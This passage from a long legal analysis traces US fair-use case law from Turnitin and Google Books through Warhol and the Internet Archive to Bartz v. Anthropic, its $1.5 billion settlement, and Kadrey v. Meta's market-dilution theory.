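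The essays were also unpublished, and authors have a strong claim to decide when their work first appears. Traxler found no harm to that interest because no employee had read the essays and the company had sent them only to the students' own instructors. The students also alleged that Turnitin would send a full paper to other clients on request. They had no evidence that this had happened to theirs, so he ruled only on the archive.

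The students' best theory of market harm involved websites that sell ready-made essays. An archived essay is worth less to a cheat because Turnitin will recognise it. Traxler compared this with a harsh review that puts people off a book. Both reduce demand without supplying a substitute, and copyright does not protect against that kind of loss. The students had also testified that they would not sell their work to cheats. They had very little market to lose, so the case is of limited use for judging market harm to novels that sell.

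### Searching millions of books

In 2004 Google began scanning books lent by major research libraries and gave each library digital copies of its own volumes. A group of universities pooled these copies in the HathiTrust Digital Library, which held over ten million works. *Success has many copies* (Tushnet, 2014) describes how a search there returned page numbers and the number of times a term appeared on each page, but none of the text. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that copying whole books for this kind of search was fair use. The reason, according to Laboratorium's *Google Books Round 86* (2014), is that authors write to be read, not to be searched. HathiTrust kept four copies of each book, two of them on backup tapes, and the court accepted these as sensible precautions.

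HathiTrust also gave the full text to people who could not read print because of a disability. Courthouse News reported that Judge Barrington Parker compared this to translating a book for people who cannot read English, which is not transformative and normally requires permission. The court still found that giving these readers entire unlicensed copies was fair use, partly because publishers sold so little in formats they could use.

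Google, a commercial company, offered the public more than HathiTrust did. By 2015 it had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. Its search engine listed every scanned book containing a term and showed short extracts, or "snippets". Google also let researchers chart how often people had used a word or phrase over the centuries. It ran no advertisements beside the results and took no payment when a user followed a link to buy a book. Three authors took the case to appeal, including Jim Bouton, who wrote the baseball memoir *Ball Four*.

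Google restricted the snippets in several ways:

- Each was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines of a 24-line page.
- A search for a term showed at most three snippets from a book and no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even on another computer, produced the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.
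- It removed a book from snippet view if the copyright owner asked.

The authors' lawyers hired researchers to get around these limits. After weeks of searching for different words, the researchers had recovered less than 16 per cent of each of the plaintiffs' books, mostly in scattered fragments.

In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit found Google's use fair. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 article, according to ARL, an association of research libraries. The court found Google's purpose transformative because it gave people information about books. Snippets served the same purpose. Leval gave the example of a reader looking for books on Einstein's theories, who might find a book that mentions Einstein 39 times but need a snippet to see that Einstein is the author's cat. The court held that Google's desire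 for profit did not outweigh this purpose, since reviewers, journalists and parodists usually work for profit too.

In assessing the amount copied, Leval gave less weight to how much Google scanned than to how much text became "accessible to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". Google had to copy every page, or its search engine could not reliably show users whether a word appeared in a book. He thought random fragments were a poor substitute for a book even if they added up to 16 per cent of it, and he reserved judgment on a continuous passage of that length.

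Leval accepted that Google would cost the authors some sales. A student who only needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, for example, can find it in a snippet and skip the biography, but the biographer's copyright does not cover that fact. To count against fair use, the loss had to be significant and come from people getting the author's expression without buying it. Licences that let the public read substantial parts of a book did not help the authors' case either, because Google's search gave no such access.

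#### The security of the scans

The authors also feared that hackers would steal the scans and put whole books online. Leval accepted in principle that a copier with a good purpose could lose its defence by unreasonably exposing a book to theft on a scale that destroyed its value, but he rejected the argument on the evidence. Google kept the scans on computers isolated from the public internet, under the same protection as its own confidential information, and the authors' own security expert praised its systems. The authors could not identify any theft. They relied on Google's warning to its investors that breaches were possible, which Leval regarded as ordinary prudence.

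The Second Circuit also considered the copies that Google supplied to participating libraries, which had downloaded at least 2.7 million complete digital books. Each library could download only books from its own collection, and its contract required it to respect copyright and keep the files from the general public. The libraries wanted the copies for the kind of searching that the court had already approved in *HathiTrust*, whereas MP3.com's subscribers, who also owned their CDs, had wanted copies to listen to. Leval held that Google did not infringe by supplying copies for a fair use, and that the mere possibility of a library misusing its copies did not make Google liable.

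### The theory of non-expressive use

The 2009 article *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, by Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, sets out a theory that explains the results for Turnitin, HathiTrust and Google Books. Copyright protects an author's expression, including the choice and arrangement of words, but not facts or ideas. An unlicensed copy does harm when somebody reads it instead of buying the book. A program that counts words or compares strings of letters doesn't show the author's expression to anyone. Its users learn something about the book, such as whether it mentions Einstein, but still have to get the book to read it. Sag calls this "non-expressive use" and argues that it should generally be lawful, however much text the machine copies.

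Traxler emphasised that Turnitin's use had nothing to do with expression, and Leval measured Google's copying by what readers could see, but neither judge created an exemption for machines. Both went through all four fair use factors, and Leval's concern about hackers would make little sense if a copy that nobody reads were automatically lawful. Sag celebrated the Google ruling in *Second Circuit clears the last hurdle for Google Book Search* but acknowledged that it cited none of the briefs from outside supporters.

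The main legal objection is that the reproduction right covers even a single private copy. Justice Blackmun raised this objection to home taping, and Reinhardt read the statute the same way when he held that intermediate copying can infringe.

A supporter of the theory can accept this and treat the lack of readers as a reason to find fair use, since it is relevant to the purpose of the copying, how much of the work reaches the public and the likelihood of lost sales. This version is easier to defend but protects copiers less, because an owner can still point to other harm, such as lost licence fees or a new competitor.

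The theory is also harder to apply to AI because of what a model takes from the text. Turnitin can detect copied text even if the text is nonsense. A language model learns from authors' choice and ordering of words, and it can then write new prose. For this reason, the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 study rejected the claim that training is inherently non-expressive. The three services that best fit the theory supplied facts about existing texts and did not write new ones. Accolade did sell creative works that competed with Sega's, but it had used Sega's code only to learn how the console worked.

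### Warhol and the meaning of a new purpose

These victories depended heavily on the courts' view that the uses were transformative. The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to review the Google decision, arguing that the Second Circuit's focus on transformative use overrode the factors Congress had listed. The Court declined in 2016 but narrowed the concept in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

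In 1984 the magazine *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let Andy Warhol use her portrait of Prince as the reference for one illustration. Warhol went on to make a series of images from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's publisher, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another image from the series on the cover of a commemorative issue, but Goldsmith received nothing.

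The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning, turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a new meaning was not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor found that the specific use at issue, the licence to Condé Nast, had essentially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. When two works share a purpose and the second is commercial, the copier needs some other justification for borrowing. She reasoned that if any new meaning were enough, film-makers could adapt novels without permission, and authors would lose their right to control derivative works.

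The Court ruled only on the first factor, and its decision weakens the search cases less than the defenses of artists like Warhol. Google used *Ball Four* to answer searches, while Bouton's readers used it to learn about baseball, and Google had not claimed to give the book a new meaning. Leval had also warned in 2015 against taking "transformative" too literally and said that a copier must justify what it takes. But *Warhol* makes it harder to defend copying solely because the technology is new, since a court must also ask whether the original already serves the copier's purpose.

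### Lending whole scans to readers

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans online. It normally lent no more copies of a book at once than it and its partner libraries held in print, a practice known as controlled digital lending. For about twelve weeks in 2020, while the pandemic kept libraries closed, it lifted this limit. Four publishers sued over 127 books that they also sold or licensed as e-books.

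In *Hachette Book Group v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit held that the Archive's lending was not fair use, even with the usual limit on simultaneous loans. Judge Beth Robinson found nothing transformative in giving readers the complete book to read, which is what the publishers' own e-books do. The court disagreed with the trial judge and found the Archive's use non-commercial because it is a charity, but all four fair use factors still favoured the publishers.

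The evidence on market harm was closer than the result suggests. The Archive's experts reported no measurable damage to sales, and the publishers produced no data showing any. But the Archive had the burden of proof, and the court found its studies unconvincing. Robinson inferred harm from the service itself, reasoning that if anyone could do what the Archive did, libraries and readers would have little reason to pay for e-books they could borrow as free scans. Rakoff reasoned similarly in *MP3.com*, where buying the discs did not entitle the company to take over the market for hearing them online.

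Google and the Internet Archive both scanned entire printed books without permission. Google's users still had to buy or borrow a book to read it, while the Archive's users could read the scan. Leval had anticipated the Archive's case in 2015, when he wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had made its digitised books accessible to the public.

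## Bartz v. Anthropic separates training from a pirated library, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic had done both kinds of copying at issue in the earlier cases. It downloaded books from pirate sites, much as Cecilia Gonzalez had downloaded songs, and it copied books in private to build a product that showed readers none of the text, much as Accolade had copied Sega's programs. Judge Alsup ruled on the two separately in his *Order on Fair Use* (23 June 2025). He held that copying books to train language models was fair use, as was scanning books Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Two months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

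### How Anthropic got its books

In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million files from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic used BitTorrent for both of the larger downloads, according to Alsup's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The downloads totaled more than seven million files but fewer distinct titles, because popular books tended to appear in all three collections.

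Anthropic could have bought books from the start but, according to Alsup, preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later became wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and its models performed worse once it stopped. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent major publishers an email or two about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, and had them scanned, while keeping the pirated files.

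Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on its fair use defence. Judge Alsup therefore had to read the disputed evidence in the authors' favour. He also interpreted gaps in the evidence to the disadvantage of Anthropic, which had resisted disclosing which books it had trained on.

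### One use or several

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single use, training, and that every earlier copy was a step towards it. The authors said that building a library was a separate use, and Alsup agreed. He relied on *Warhol* and looked at what Anthropic did with the books rather than its stated intent. Anthropic had trained on only some of them. It kept the others, along with books it had decided never to train on again, and "hundreds of engineers" could access the files.

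Alsup modeled his reasoning on a 1992 case against the oil company Texaco, which Pierre Leval decided as a trial judge. Texaco had paid for the scientific journals in its central library. Its researchers still infringed when they copied articles for their personal collections, although copying an article for use in the laboratory might have been fair. Alsup concluded that an exciting end product does not excuse every copy made to develop it.

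Anthropic replied that the Ninth Circuit had not divided the copying in *Sega* into separate uses. Alsup answered that Accolade had bought its cartridges and then copied them solely to make its games compatible, so there was only one purpose to consider. *Sega* and *Connectix* allow an engineer to make the extra copies a project reasonably needs, but in his view neither case entitled the engineer to get the original without paying for it.

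He then applied the four fair use factors to each use:

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
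| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Engineers had also made copies from the library for purposes other than training. Alsup left these undecided because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

### Why the training copies were fair

On the first fair use factor, Alsup called training transformative, and "spectacularly so". Anthropic had used the books to map statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a model could answer new prompts with new writing. He compared the model to a reader who studies good books to become a writer.

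The authors objected that Anthropic wanted their creative expression, and Alsup accepted the evidence that it did. Anthropic valued books with "good writing" because its customers wanted Claude to write well. The theory of non-expressive use therefore fits this case badly, but Alsup's reasoning did not depend on it. He reasoned that copyright does not protect grammar, composition or the general craft of writing, and that Claude had not given the public any author's protected expression.

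The second factor counted against Anthropic because all the books, including the non-fiction, contained expressive writing. It had little effect on the result.

Anthropic had copied whole books, but on the third factor Alsup followed Leval's approach in the Google case and asked how much text had become available to the public. The authors' better argument was that Anthropic did not need their books, because it could have trained on others or paid staff to write examples of good prose. Alsup accepted this but required only that the copying be reasonably necessary. He found that even a training set made up mostly of other text would have needed hundreds of thousands of books, so using any one book was about as reasonable as using another. That finding does not explain why a developer that needs so many books cannot pay for them.

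The authors claimed that training would cause two kinds of market harm: a flood of competing books produced by models, and lost fees from an emerging market in licences for AI training. Alsup assumed that both claims were factually correct but ruled that neither harm counted. He wrote that copyright does not protect authors from competition by new works or entitle them to a market in licences for this use.

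Alsup's treatment of licences contrasts with *MP3.com*, where Judge Rakoff protected a licensing market that record companies had only begun to develop. They differed because Alsup, unlike Rakoff, had already found the use transformative under the first factor, and an owner cannot expect to charge for a fair use. A court that did not find training transformative would have much more reason to count the lost licence fees.

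### No infringing output, and copies assumed inside the model

The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books, and Alsup compared Anthropic's filters to the limits Google had put on its snippets. He relied on the absence of infringing output under the first, third and fourth factors, and he wrote twice that the case would have been different if the output had infringed. The authors could still bring that case if the facts changed.

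The authors argued that training had compressed their works into the models, and cited an internal document's statement that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Alsup assumed that each model held compressed copies and could have reproduced books almost word for word if prompted. He still found fair use, because any copies that training reasonably required inside the model served the same transformative purpose as the other training copies.

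*Bartz* therefore does not settle whether a model's weights contain copies, and courts have since disagreed on this. The ruling also does not easily apply to a company that publishes its weights, because Anthropic's filters were separate software and would not come with a downloaded model. The plaintiffs based their claims only on the reproduction right, so Alsup did not consider whether a model could be an unauthorised adaptation of their books.

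### The scans and the comparison with Napster

Alsup approved Anthropic's scans because they replaced paper books that the company had bought and was entitled to keep. Each scan took up less space and was searchable, and because the company destroyed the paper original, the number of copies did not increase. This reasoning was narrower than Anthropic's argument that scanning was a step towards training, and it would have applied even if the company had never trained a model.

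The authors said they could have charged more for a digital copy. Alsup assumed this was true but found nothing in the Copyright Act that entitled them to charge different prices for the same book in different formats. He treated the fourth factor as neutral.

He contrasted Anthropic's scans with *Napster*, where users had also claimed to be space-shifting but their copies reached millions of other people. No evidence showed that Anthropic had shared a scan outside the company or meant to. MP3.com and the Internet Archive had also copied discs and books that they owned, and both lost after delivering the contents to the public. This part of the ruling thus relied heavily, though not solely, on the absence of redistribution. A company that kept both the paper book and the scan would have a weaker claim to this defence.

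### Why the pirated library was not fair use

Anthropic also kept its pirated books private, but that did not make copying them fair use. Alsup cited *Napster* again, this time alongside *Gonzalez*, for the view that copying a work to avoid paying for it is not transformative. He wrote that a person who copies a textbook from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop".

The other factors also weighed against Anthropic. It had copied entire books in case some proved useful, and each pirated copy displaced demand for a copy it could have bought. Anthropic argued that the loss of one sale was too small to matter. Alsup replied that a court must consider what would happen if everyone could do the same, and he quoted Anthropic's own lawyer, who had conceded that letting people take any textbook they liked for research "would destroy the academic publishing market".

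Anthropic also pointed out that it could have borrowed books from a library, as Google had, or bought them second-hand, and the authors would have received nothing either way. This is a fair point about how much the authors lost, but Alsup answered that Anthropic had done neither. Buying some of the same books later did not undo the infringement, although he thought it might reduce the damages.

Alsup's holding on piracy is narrower than some of his language. He doubted that anyone could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book that was on sale, and he called such copying "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the copier immediately used the file for a fair purpose and then discarded it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its files indefinitely. He contrasted Anthropic with an image search engine that had copied full-size pictures,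 made thumbnails from them and deleted the full-size copies. Despite his doubts, the ruling therefore leaves open whether a developer could lawfully download pirated books, train on them immediately and then delete them.

No jury had found Anthropic liable. Judge Alsup had denied its request to end the claim without a trial and ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages.

### The schoolchildren and the reading of Warhol

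In the order's most disputed passage, Alsup likened the authors' complaint that AI training would lead to many competing books to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later in *Kadrey*, because one person using a model can produce far more competing work than a pupil who has learned to write.

A child can also learn from a borrowed book without copying it, while a developer cannot train a model without making many copies. The U.S. Copyright Office had similarly observed in its study a month earlier that students may not copy every book in a library to educate themselves. Alsup partly allowed for this difference when he said that readers may have to pay to get a text in the first place, and he refused to excuse the pirated copies. But he did not explain why a comparison with reading, which copyright does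 not restrict, should settle whether copying is fair.

The best argument for Alsup's position is that lawful competition does not become unlawful merely because there is a lot of it. If a new thriller takes nothing protected from *The Herd*, Bartz could not stop a human author from publishing it, however many sales she lost. This argument is strong against a claim that the new thriller infringes, but weaker on the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the copying's effect on the market and does not expressly require that the harm come from an infringing book. Because Alsup excluded this kind of harm as a matter of law, he never had to consider how large it was.

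His use of *Warhol* is open to challenge from both sides. Anthropic objected that he had divided one project into artificial pieces. A good reply is that Anthropic kept some books without training on them, but that reply would not work against a developer that trained on every book it copied.

An author could object that Alsup described the purpose of training too abstractly. The Warhol Foundation had lost on the first factor because Warhol's picture served the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph and the licence was commercial. Anthropic trained Claude to write well for paying customers, and some of what they ask for will serve the same purposes as a novel or a history book. Alsup discussed the company's commercial status when he considered the scans, but not the purpose of training. A defence of his approach depends on Claude's output, because nobody alleged that users saw any of Bartz's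 prose in it, whereas the magazine's readers saw Goldsmith's photograph in Warhol's picture.

### From three writers to a class

The three writers had identified six of their works among the pirated files. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, Anthropic would have owed $900,000. The sum at stake grew on 17 July 2025, when Alsup let the writers represent other copyright owners in a class action. He wrote that their lawyers could prove infringement by showing "Napster-style downloading of millions of works".

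The comparison was to Napster users downloading songs. Class members had to own the reproduction right, and the claim did not require proof that Anthropic had given a copy of a book to anyone.

Alsup certified a class only for books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, leaving out Books3 and the scanned books. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. It also had to be registered with the Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These limits allowed every class member to seek statutory damages. The final list contained 482,460 works, about a tenth of the five million distinct works Anthropic had assumed when estimating its possible damages.

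### What the settlement cost

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, but the parties agreed on settlement terms on 25 August 2025, before the court ruled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion in four instalments over about two years and would get none of it back if owners failed to claim. The table shows the 482,460 works multiplied by the settlement rate and by the main statutory rates.

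| Amount per work | What it represents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96.5 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $361.8 million |
| About $3,109 | Settlement, before costs | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was a little over four times the ordinary minimum and about 2 per cent of the maximum. The maximum was more a theoretical limit than a forecast. In his *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Alsup described $750 as the most common award in copyright cases. He thought the authors had a strong case on the downloading, but a jury could have found that Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair, and he could have reduced an award that grossly exceeded the evidence. The authors also risked losing everything on appeal.

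### What the settlement released

Owners who accepted the settlement gave up their claims over Anthropic's past torrenting, scanning and storage of the listed works, and its past training on them. The release covers uploading, including "seeding", which means sending pieces of a file to other BitTorrent users after finishing one's own download. Anthropic therefore settled possible distribution claims as well as the copying claims on which the case was based. Owners kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. The agreement gives the company no licence for future training.

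Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies originating from them, within 30 days of final judgment unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It could keep its scans. The court held that one objector's request to delete AI models went beyond the settlement, although, taken literally, copies originating from the pirated files might include a model that had memorised them, given Alsup's assumption about compressed copies.

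Anthropic stated in the agreement that it had not used any part of those two collections to train a commercially released language model. This is compatible with Alsup's finding that it had trained models on portions of both, since a company can train models without releasing them commercially. Anthropic did not mention Books3 in the statement.

### Final approval and the appeals

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The Associated Press described it in *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) as the first major AI copyright settlement. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3 per cent. Owners of 1,802 works had opted out in time and could still sue on their own.

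Martínez-Olguín overruled all the objections. Some owners had complained that the list omitted unregistered books, and she answered that the settlement did not affect claims over those books. She also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million. A calculation published in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) put the remaining money at about $3,127 per claimed work, before interest. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher will usually split this equally.

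Three appeals followed in August, according to Writer Beware. Law firms filed two of them over fees, and under the agreement, fee appeals do not delay the settlement's effective date. A class member filed the third, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books and the size of the payments. The court told her to refile it in the proper form. An appeal like hers could delay payment until the courts resolve it. Meanwhile, about 100 authors and publishers who had opted out were pursuing their own lawsuits against Anthropic.

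## Kadrey v. Meta and the question of market harm, 2025

On 25 June 2025, two days after Alsup's order, Judge Chhabria ruled in the same court that Meta had made fair use of the books it trained its models on. He disagreed with Alsup on two points: he excused Meta's downloads from shadow libraries because their purpose was training, and he thought a flood of AI-written books could make training unlawful even if none of them copied anyone's words. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had almost no evidence of such a flood. Chhabria wrote that unlicensed training will be illegal "in many circumstances" and that his ruling showed only that these authors "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

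### How Meta got the books

The plaintiffs included the comedian Sarah Silverman, who had written a memoir, and the novelists Junot Díaz and Andrew Sean Greer. Meta's engineers especially wanted books for training its Llama models because books are long, consistent and well written. Meta first tried to license them, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors, rather than publishers, generally held the rights to license books for training, and only one publisher proposed a price.

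In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to find out whether its books were worth training on, planning to license them if they were. The following spring, after the question had reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the company decided to train on the pirated files. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of the books certain publishers could have licensed to it. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books in all.

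Meta did not dispute that this copying infringed the reproduction right unless it was fair use, and both sides asked for summary judgment on that defence. Neither side asked for a ruling on the authors' separate claim that Meta had distributed their books while torrenting, so that claim remained pending.

### Why training was transformative

Chhabria wrote that there was "no serious question" that Meta's use was highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, but use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write code. Several plaintiffs had used language models to find recipes, get tax advice or do research. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, which counted against the company, but the first factor still favored it.

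He also found no sign that Meta had built Llama to write books that would compete with the plaintiffs'. He noted that training a model for that purpose could be less transformative, because its developer would be using books to produce substitutes for them.

Law professors supporting the authors argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so the purpose is the same. Chhabria answered that people do not read by predicting missing words billions of times. He added that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta was making a tool that anyone could use to create new work. The scale of Llama's use therefore helped Meta on the first factor but would make its position much weaker on the fourth.

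Meta had less success with the theory of non-expressive use. It described training as collecting statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax. Chhabria replied that people express their ideas through these things. Google's search engine would have worked equally well on books full of gibberish, but Llama needed good prose. He held that *Sega* and *Connectix* did not apply, because the engineers in those cases had copied code only to reach its functional parts. This reasoning came under the second factor, which rarely decides a case, so it did Meta little harm at that stage. On the third factor, he accepted the copying of whole books because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

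### Repeated text and lost licence fees

Chhabria treated the fourth factor, market harm, as the most important. He first considered whether people could get the plaintiffs' books from Llama without buying them. Meta had given its models extra training to stop them repeating copyrighted text. Its expert used prompts designed to make them reproduce their training data, and no model produced more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert tested the Llama model most prone to repetition, and it produced 50 tokens in only 60 per cent of her tests. She conceded that it could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

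Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, far less than the Second Circuit had allowed Google to show in snippets. Chhabria therefore concluded that repeated text did not threaten sales. His finding covers only these plaintiffs' books, and researchers have extracted far more of some well-known novels from a Llama model.

The authors devoted most of their argument on market harm to lost licence fees. They said they would have been willing to license their books for training, but Meta never asked them. Chhabria ruled, as Alsup had, that such losses do not count, because counting them would be circular. Anyone who copies without a licence has failed to pay a fee for that use, so if the missing fee were enough to show market harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case. Courts therefore ignore lost fees for transformative uses, and it made no difference whether a market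 for training licences existed.

### The theory of market dilution

Market dilution is the harm to a work's sales when many AI-generated works compete with it without copying it. Chhabria argues that copying books to train a model makes it better at producing long, creative text. People can then use it to generate books in a fraction of the time an author needs, and sell them or give them away. Some readers will choose those books over human-written ones, and others will never notice the human-written ones among so many. Authors will then earn less, which weakens the incentive to write that copyright exists to provide.

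He expected the damage to vary by author and type of work. Readers would still buy Agatha Christie's novels, but AI-written mysteries might prevent "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough books to keep writing. He thought news articles and gardening guides were more vulnerable than most novels, and romances and spy stories more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

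Courts had rarely needed to consider market dilution. One new thriller takes few sales from another, and a search engine such as Google's could show people only parts of the original books. But a language model can produce millions of competing works. Chhabria thought that authors who could prove dilution would often win the fourth factor, and with it the case.

A model trained only on books whose copyright had expired could also write competing novels, so Chhabria compared the real market with one in which developers had trained models without copyrighted books, and counted only the additional harm. Removing a single author's book would hardly change a model, but courts assess what would happen if everyone copied as the defendant did, so the comparison removes all the copyrighted books together. He expected a substantial difference because of evidence that books improve a model's creativity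 and its handling of long texts.

### Why these authors could not prove it

The authors mentioned dilution neither in their complaint nor in their own motion for summary judgment. Chhabria repeatedly asked about AI content flooding the market at the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), but by then the main period for gathering evidence was over. One of the authors' experts had briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria found that this left four questions unanswered:

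- Could Llama write such books, or would it be able to soon?
- Did the AI-generated books compete with these plaintiffs' books?
- How many sales did they take?
- How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not train on copyrighted books?

Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales. The analysis covered only a short period and could not rule out later harm, and Meta had the burden of proving fair use. But the plaintiffs had offered only speculation in reply, and Chhabria said a defendant's evidence on market harm prevails if nobody counters it.

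The plaintiffs also argued that Judge Chhabria could infer harm without data, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette*. That court had to infer only that some readers would take a free copy of a book over a paid one. Chhabria said this case required many more inferences. He would have to infer that people could use Llama to write competing books, that they would do so, that readers would buy those books instead of ones written by humans, that the plaintiffs in particular would lose sales, and that training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books.

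Chhabria acknowledged that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality". The authors could have avoided summary judgment with any evidence of dilution that would have allowed a jury to find for them. They were also poorly suited to test the dilution theory, because most were famous, and Chhabria thought well-known writers had the least to fear from AI competition.

### Whether lawful competition can count as harm

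Alsup had rejected dilution as a matter of law, reasoning that copyright does not protect authors from competing works. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes the same objection. In a brief quoted in Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise argued that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* books, has no right to keep non-infringing AI-assisted romances off the market, even if readers turn to them.

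Meta relied on *Sega*, where the Ninth Circuit had tolerated competition from Accolade's games. Chhabria distinguished it because Accolade's games had gained nothing from Sega's creative expression, while training on authors' prose improved Llama's writing. He also pointed out that a reader who buys an AI romance instead of a human one is substituting one for the other, which is the effect the fourth factor measures.

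His position is stronger than the *Bridgerton* example suggests, because the dilution theory would help Quinn get payment from a company that had copied her books to build a writing tool, but would not let her ban anyone's novel.

The theory is weaker at explaining what causes the lost sales. An AI romance competes with *Bridgerton* mainly through its setting, plot conventions and style, none of which belongs to Quinn. Chhabria said under the first factor that Llama could imitate the plaintiffs' styles because copyright does not protect style. That point is compatible with his theory, since it concerns Meta's purpose and the theory concerns the effects of its copying. But he still has to explain why Quinn's copyright should compensate her for competition in things she does not own. His answer is that the model needed her expression to compete so well. The case therefore depends heavily on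 his fourth question, how much copyrighted books add to a model's ability to write rival ones.

Critics also worry that the theory could reach beyond AI. Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use and employs Kang, argued in its own brief that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Chhabria limited the rule by scale, reasoning that someone who writes one competing book at a time does too little damage to matter, but he did not say how much damage would be enough.

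The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in its study the month before Chhabria's opinion. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, criticises the Office for adopting a "new, untested" theory. Chhabria was the first judge to develop the theory in an opinion, but he could have ruled for Meta on the lack of evidence alone, without deciding whether dilution counts as market harm.

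### Downloads judged by their purpose

The authors argued that downloading from shadow libraries was piracy and so could not be fair use. Chhabria replied that this assumed the answer, because a court must decide whether copying was fair before calling it unlawful. He agreed that downloading a book and training on it are different uses, but held that a court must judge the download "in light of its ultimate, highly transformative purpose". He cited Alsup's order as contrary authority.

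Judge Chhabria thought it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries. The comparison makes Meta's position look stronger than it was because, as he admitted, Meta was better able than the researcher to get its books elsewhere.

Chhabria and Alsup disagreed partly because the facts of their cases differed. Anthropic kept its pirated books indefinitely for any use that might arise. Two Meta employees said that, as far as they knew, the company had used every download for training or related work, and the authors had no evidence to the contrary. Chhabria considered the 2022 test download a reasonable first step towards training. Meta had also compared its files with publishers' catalogues to see whether licensing was still worthwhile, but he saw no sign that this had required further copying. He added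 that even if some copies had gone unused, *Connectix* does not require a fair user to make as few copies as possible.

Different facts explain only part of the disagreement between the two judges. Both relied on the Google case, Chhabria because the Second Circuit had assessed Google's scans by their purpose, and Alsup because Google had started with books that libraries lawfully owned. Alsup had counted each pirated copy as a lost sale, but Chhabria thought "isolated sales to AI developers" too minor to outweigh such a transformative purpose. Chhabria never explained why Meta's purpose required pirated copies when it could have bought the books, although this was Alsup's strongest point.

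Alsup's approach would nevertheless cost future developers less, because they could comply by buying second-hand books, as Anthropic did. Chhabria's approach would also require them to buy licences if authors could prove dilution, regardless of how the developers had obtained the books.

### File-sharing precedents and benefit to the libraries

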